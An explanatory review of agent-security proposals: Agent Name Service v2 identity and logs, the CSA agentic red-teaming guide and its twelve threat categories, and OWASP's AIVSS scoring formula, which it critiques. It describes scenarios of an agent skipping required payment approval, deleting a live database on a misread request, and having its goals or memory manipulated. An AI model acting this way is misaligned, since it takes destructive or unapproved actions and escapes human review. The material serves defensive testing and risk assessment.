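The second version, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), is from April 2026, and its first author, Scott Courtney, is a GoDaddy employee. It settles who owns a name by using domains that people already own. The new names have only a version and a domain after the prefix, as in `ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com`. The registration authority chooses a value, and the applicant proves control of the domain by publishing that value in the domain's DNS records or on its website.

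The agent has two certificates. An ordinary server certificate from a public authority covers the domain and stays the same when the software changes. An identity certificate covers one version of the agent and comes from a private authority, because the rules for public authorities do not allow the kind of name it contains. Every change to the agent's code requires a new version number, a new registration and a new identity certificate.

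The registration authority also enters each registration and revocation in a public log that only grows. The log's operator reduces every entry to a short code called a hash, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that an entry is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies only about log₂ *n* hashes, or roughly 30 for a billion entries.

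The log shows which version the owner declared and when, but not whether the owner is running that version. One problem Courtney and colleagues set out to solve is that a supplier can pass a security audit and then quietly change its AI model. Version 2 has no direct way to detect a change the supplier doesn't declare, and they leave this to future work.

### The $50,000 payment

In Courtney and colleagues' other example, a company's payment agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. A fraudster registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and gets a valid certificate for it. The fraudster can pass all three levels of checking that Version 2 offers.

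| Tier | What the paying agent checks | What the fraudster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | The server's certificate is valid | A certificate for the look-alike domain |
| Silver | The domain's DNS records also list that certificate, and DNSSEC protects them from forgery | DNSSEC on the look-alike domain |
| Gold | The log also contains the agent's registration | An ANS registration for the look-alike domain |

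The upper tiers still help against other attacks. Silver helps if a criminal tricks a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for the supplier's real domain, and Gold makes it hard to alter a registration secretly. But domain control proves only that the same party controls the agent and the domain, and the fraudster controls both.

The payer therefore needs proof of the organisation. Version 2 supports organisation-validated certificates and the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a company worldwide, but requires neither. The code is public, so a fraudster could copy the supplier's, and it is good evidence only if someone has confirmed that the supplier itself made the registration. Even then, a fraudster could set up a real company with a similar name.

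The most reliable defence is to compare the agent's domain or company code with the one in the supplier's contract. A payer that did this would catch the look-alike domain even at Bronze, without ANS. The organisational checks matter more when two companies have never dealt with each other and have no contract.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection to certificate systems is that everyone depends on a few authorities. In the first version of ANS, every agent had to trust the registry's own certificate authority. In the second, one company may run both the registration authority and the log, and could then forge entries. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the log's final hash on a separate ledger so that nobody can rewrite old entries unnoticed, but the company could still add false new ones. They also want many competing registries, but leave a shared system for them to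 future work. That system will have to come fairly soon if agents become common, because the draft's target for a registry is only 1,000 registrations an hour, and at that rate one registry would take more than a century to register a billion agents.

DNSSEC is another difficulty because most domain owners have never turned it on. The registration authority only warns applicants who lack it, so their agents can register but cannot reach Silver, or Gold, which includes the Silver check. A paying agent can still look in the log, which may be more useful than the missing check.

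Revocation may also be too slow for payments. The targets, which no measurements support, are five minutes for a revoked identity certificate to appear in status checks and a day for a monitoring service to notice a changed DNS record. The registry also waits for reports from several monitors before acting, so that one malicious monitor cannot shut down an honest agent. A paying agent can reduce the risk by checking the log just before it sends money. But if the log is unreachable, the draft's rule is to fall back to Silver and record the downgrade. An attacker who could block access to the log would benefit from that rule, so stopping would be safer for a large payment.

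GoDaddy has a commercial interest in a standard that gives every agent a domain name, so its support is weak evidence that the rest of the industry wants ANS. That interest doesn't make the design wrong. Using domains fixes the "AcmeCorp" problem, and the draft allows any organisation to run a registry or a log.

ANS also competes with DNS-AID, which also uses DNS records to help agents find each other, and HCS-14, a separate standard for agent identities. Courtney and colleagues say that ANS can work alongside both. They say an agent can use DNS-AID to find where to connect, and ANS to help decide whether to trust what it finds there. Developers may still prefer to support only one.

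ANS does not have official approval, though none of these proposals has to wait for it. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Courtney and colleagues submitted theirs as individuals, without the backing of a working group. Such drafts last six months, and the April version reached that limit on 15 October 2026.

### Domains or decentralized identifiers

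Huang is an author of both the identity paper and ANS, but the two differ in how much an agent depends on outside parties. The identity paper's DIDs are meant to free agents from dependence on any one provider. In version 2 of ANS, an agent depends on a domain, a registration authority and a private certificate authority. If the owner lets the domain expire, the agent eventually loses its registration.

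Courtney and colleagues present the two as complementary. An owner can add a DID to an ANS registration as extra evidence of who is responsible for the agent. They also object that DIDs have no built-in link to domains, but one type, did:web, is based on a domain name. Both the identity paper and the ANS draft mention it.

For the $50,000 payment, a domain is the better choice, because a company probably already knows its supplier's website. Domains are less practical for temporary agents. Huang's case against ordinary logins relied heavily on agents that exist for minutes, and the identity paper includes a hypothetical online shop that runs thousands of them. Under version 2, each would need a domain name and its own registration, which could take two minutes to process. A shop could instead register one permanent agent with ANS and have it issue short-lived credentials to the rest.

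## Red-team testing and risk scoring for agents (from May 2025)

A threat model lists what might go wrong with an agent, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could fool it. MAESTRO also gives little help in deciding which threat to deal with first. Since May 2025, Huang has led or co-led work on both problems: a guide to testing agents by attacking them, and a system for scoring their weaknesses.

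### The red-teaming guide

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang, 2025) on 28 May 2025. Huang was the lead author and co-chaired the working group behind it with Nick Hamilton. The guide began as an internal project at Huang's company, DistributedApps.ai, and grew out of a list of threats to agents that he had started, using research by Vishwas Manral of Precize. The CSA then developed it jointly with the OWASP AI Exchange, another OWASP project on AI security. About fifty people contributed to the guide or reviewed it.

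The guide has twelve threat categories:

| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent Authorization and Control Hijacking | An attacker takes over the agent's permissions or commands |
| Checker-Out-of-the-Loop | The person or program that should review an action gets no chance to |
| Agent Critical System Interaction | The agent operates important equipment or infrastructure unsafely |
| Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
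| Agent Hallucination Exploitation | An attacker takes advantage of facts the agent invents |
| Agent Impact Chain and Blast Radius | Damage spreads from one agent to other systems |
| Agent Knowledge Base Poisoning | An attacker plants false information in the agent's reference material |
| Agent Memory and Context Manipulation | An attacker alters what the agent remembers |
| Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | An attacker abuses the coordination between agents |
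| Agent Resource and Service Exhaustion | An attacker uses up the agent's computing power or budget |
| Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Attacks | An attacker tampers with software the agent relies on |
| Agent Untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did |

According to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI Red Teaming*, a summary of the guide, each category has test requirements, step-by-step procedures, example prompts and advice on logging. A tester picks a category that applies to the agent, turns the requirement into a pass-or-fail condition, runs the test and saves the logs as evidence.

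To illustrate Checker-Out-of-the-Loop with the invoice agent, suppose a manager must approve every payment above $10,000. The tester checks whether a larger payment can go out without approval, for instance when the manager's alerts are not working. On a test copy of the accounting system, the tester submits an invoice above the limit and records when the alert went out, when the manager decided and when the payment left. If the payment left before the decision, the agent failed, even if the alert arrived later.

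Huang points out that an agent can respond differently to identical inputs, so passing a test once proves little. If the agent skips the approval once in every twenty attempts on average, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. A useful record therefore includes the number of attempts as well as the outcome.

The guide is a manual with no chapter of test results, and it offers no evidence of how often real agents fail or whether testers find more weaknesses with it than without it. Huang also left ranking the weaknesses and detailed remedies out of its scope, so a team that finds several needs another source to decide which to fix first.

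### The case against the standard score

Most security teams rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to take some action for it to work. It also depends on how much the attack harms the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores of 9.0 to 10 are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

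In *CVSS Was Built for Code, Not AI Agents*, Huang argues that CVSS is good at scoring code but was never meant to score an agent's behaviour. In his example, an attacker sends an ambiguous request to an agent that manages a company's cloud services, and the agent misreads it and deletes a live database. The underlying flaw might be a small one in a language-processing library, with a CVSS score of 5.3, but the company still loses its database because the agent could act on its mistake without asking anyone.

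This example makes CVSS look weaker than it is. The current version, 4.0, has separate ratings for harm to other systems, and an assessor who knew that the agent could delete the database could rate that harm as high. A score of 5.3 makes sense only if the assessor considers the library on its own. Huang's criticism is stronger on memory and autonomy, since CVSS has no rating for whether an agent retains a planted instruction a week later or needs approval before it acts.

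### How AIVSS calculates a score

Huang leads OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) with Michael Bargury, Vineeth Sai Narajala, Bhavya Gupta and Tim Marple. More than 100 experts helped develop the first release, version 0.5, according to Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security*. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, released on 19 March 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. This version incorporates over 1,000 public comments. No later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

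In version 0.8, OWASP starts with the CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. The assessor rates each of ten "amplification factors" as 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Factor | Rated 0 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | No outside access, or reading only | Broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Ordinary language directly drives planning and tools |
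| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Many signals from its surroundings drive decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Nobody can trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | The agent can switch roles as it works |
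| Multi-agent | The agent works alone | Many agents coordinate in complex ways |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | The agent can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The calculation has two steps:

AARS = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + AARS) × M

- B is the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score.
- F is the sum of the ten factor ratings, so it runs from 0 to 10.
- T, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The default is 0.97.
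- AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount added because of the agent.
- M, the mitigation factor, is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection. The default is 1.00.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false information in the database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks company data. The CVSS score is 5.8. The assessors gave 1 to autonomy, language, context, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 to tools, non-determinism and multi-agent, and 0 to identity.

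1. The factors add up to F = 7.5.
2. The gap between the CVSS score and the maximum is 10 − 5.8 = 4.2.
3. The added risk is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.0555.
4. The total is 5.8 + 3.0555 = 8.8555. With no mitigation, M = 1 and the total stays the same.
5. OWASP rounds to one decimal place, which gives 8.9, or High.

OWASP works through one scenario for each of its ten core risks:

| Core risk | CVSS | F | AIVSS | Severity |
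|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Tool Misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Agent Access Control Violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Agent Cascading Failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Agent Orchestration and Multi-Agent Exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Agent Identity Impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Agent Memory and Context Manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
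| Insecure Agent Critical Systems Interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Agent Supply Chain and Dependency Risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Agent Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

### Does the score help a team choose?

OWASP tells teams to rank their findings by AIVSS instead of CVSS because the added risk can reorder them substantially. In its own examples, the only changes are that cascading failures moves above impersonation and a tie for first place is broken.

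This follows from the formula. If two flaws have the same F, T and M, the one with the higher CVSS score always has the higher AIVSS score, unless both reach the maximum. But their AIVSS scores are closer together than their CVSS scores. When F is 7.5 and T is 0.97, flaws with CVSS scores of 3.0 and 8.0 have AIVSS scores of 8.1 and 9.5. Even a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.3, which is High.

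The severity bands also become less useful. CVSS spreads the ten examples across all four bands, whereas AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High. OWASP advises teams to treat scores within a band as equal, so a team with these ten findings would have seven tied for top priority. The examples illustrate serious, unmitigated attacks, and a real list would probably include milder ones. Still, Huang and Habler's analysis of A2A had much the same problem.

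AIVSS is more useful for comparing the same flaw in different agents. The 5.8 flaw scores 8.9 in the public relations agent, but would score 6.6 in a simple agent with an F of 2. OWASP sensibly concludes that when most of a score comes from the agent, the team should restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy, because repairing the flaw alone will not lower the score much.

Mitigation can lower the AIVSS score below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor, because the mitigation factor M multiplies the whole total, including the CVSS part. The tool misuse example has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, which drops to 8.2 with partial protection and 6.6 with strong protection. No flaw with strong protection can score above 6.7, so none can be rated worse than Medium. That may be reasonable if the protection works, but it gives teams a strong incentive to rate their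 protection as strong. OWASP requires evidence for that rating, and describes its multiplier of 0.67 as a provisional value chosen by consensus.

The formula can also count the same danger twice. In the cascading failures example, the CVSS score already includes the harm to other agents, and the multi-agent factor then adds about 0.3 for the connections that make this harm possible.

### Adding up ordinal ratings

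OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. A 10 is worse than a 9, but the gap between them isn't necessarily the same size as the gap between a 5 and a 6, so OWASP tells teams not to average scores.

The same objection applies to the formula's ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1, which stand for none, partial and full and so give only an order. AIVSS adds these ratings, which is valid only if partial is exactly halfway and full marks for language matter as much as full marks for tools. The definitions support neither assumption. If partial were worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, the order would be the same, but the public relations example would rise from 8.9 to 9.0 and become Critical.

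A disagreement over one rating can have a bigger effect. In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually changes what an assistant is trying to do. OWASP rates self-modification as 1 because the assistant updates its own goal. But by OWASP's definitions, a 1 requires the agent to alter its tools or control flow, or to write and run code. An agent that can change only its own instructions or settings gets 0.5. Using 0.5 would lower the score from 7.1 (High) to 6.7 (Medium), the same reduction the team would get by removing the assistant's long-term memory.

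OWASP says differences between bands are meaningful and teams should act on them. That advice is too strong for scores this close to a boundary. A team could have two people score each flaw separately and review their reasons whenever they choose different bands.

The AIVSS team is also working on a version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for agents. SSVC uses a decision tree to reach a recommended action instead of a number. This would avoid adding up unlike things, although people would still have to judge which branch to take at each step.

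### A survey and an incident record

The main external check that OWASP offers for AIVSS is a December 2025 survey in which contributors ranked the ten core risks by severity. OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but the respondents had helped to build AIVSS. OWASP does not report how many people responded.

The survey results don't fit the rest of AIVSS particularly well. Contributors ranked access control violations first, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. But goal manipulation is last on OWASP's list of core risks, which OWASP says is in descending order of expert-assessed severity. Cascading failures is third on that list but was near the bottom of the survey. One scenario's score can't represent a whole category, but the two expert rankings are supposed to measure the same thing.

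The highest and lowest average ratings were also only 31% of the available range apart. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are tightly connected, but it could equally mean that contributors disagreed and their differences cancelled out. The spread of individual answers would help settle this.

OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications is better checked because it draws partly on recorded incidents. Cyber Security News reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It also reports that practitioners' votes counted for roughly 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

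Prompt injection ranked first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. The vote and the incident record agreed closely on disclosure of sensitive information, which ranked second.

Public incidents are an incomplete record, and the project relied on software classifiers to sort them, but they still gave OWASP a way to check its experts' judgment. AIVSS has no comparable test yet. OWASP plans to adjust the mitigation values as organisations report how well their protections work. It could also adjust the factors by checking whether high-scoring flaws later cause more harm.

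### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. This is the work of the Agentic Security Initiative (ASI), the part of OWASP's generative AI project that deals with agents. The ten entries are:

1. Agent Goal Hijack
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected Code Execution
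6. Memory and Context Poisoning
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
8. Cascading Failures
9. Human–Agent Trust Exploitation
10. Rogue Agents

The AIVSS team, which includes Huang, matches each entry to one main AIVSS risk and often to secondary ones. Memory poisoning has an obvious counterpart, but rogue agents do not, because the team sees them as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goals. No entry has untraceability or unsafe interaction with critical systems as its main AIVSS risk, although contributors to the AIVSS survey ranked unsafe interaction near the top.

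OWASP's AIVSS document describes the Top 10 as "largely based" on the AIVSS risks. OWASP's announcement of the Top 10 makes a weaker claim, describing a shared language that maps to AIVSS and other projects. Huang's clearest connection to the list is therefore through AIVSS, which is not enough to credit him with writing any of the entries.

Six of the ten AIVSS risks have almost the same names as categories in the red-teaming guide, which grew out of Huang's earlier list of threats, so the lists do not independently confirm each other. The AIVSS team acknowledges that the Top 10 is not independent validation of its work.

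### Combining the tools in AAGATE

In October 2025, Huang and several co-authors combined these tools in AAGATE, the Agentic AI Governance Assurance and Trust Engine. It is a design for a platform, built around the container-management software Kubernetes, that supervises a company's agents while they run. The design follows NIST's risk management framework, which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. AAGATE uses MAESTRO to map the threats, AIVSS and SSVC to measure them, and the red-teaming guide to help manage them.

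Combining these tools makes sense because MAESTRO helps identify where to look, a red-team test shows whether an attack works, and a score helps decide how urgently to respond. But errors can pass from one tool to the next. If a platform automatically restricted agents whenever a score reached High, the half-point disagreement over the assistant's self-modification would determine whether the assistant kept running. A trial of AAGATE would need to measure how many harmful actions it prevented and how much legitimate work it interrupted, and compare both with the results of ordinary access limits and human approval.
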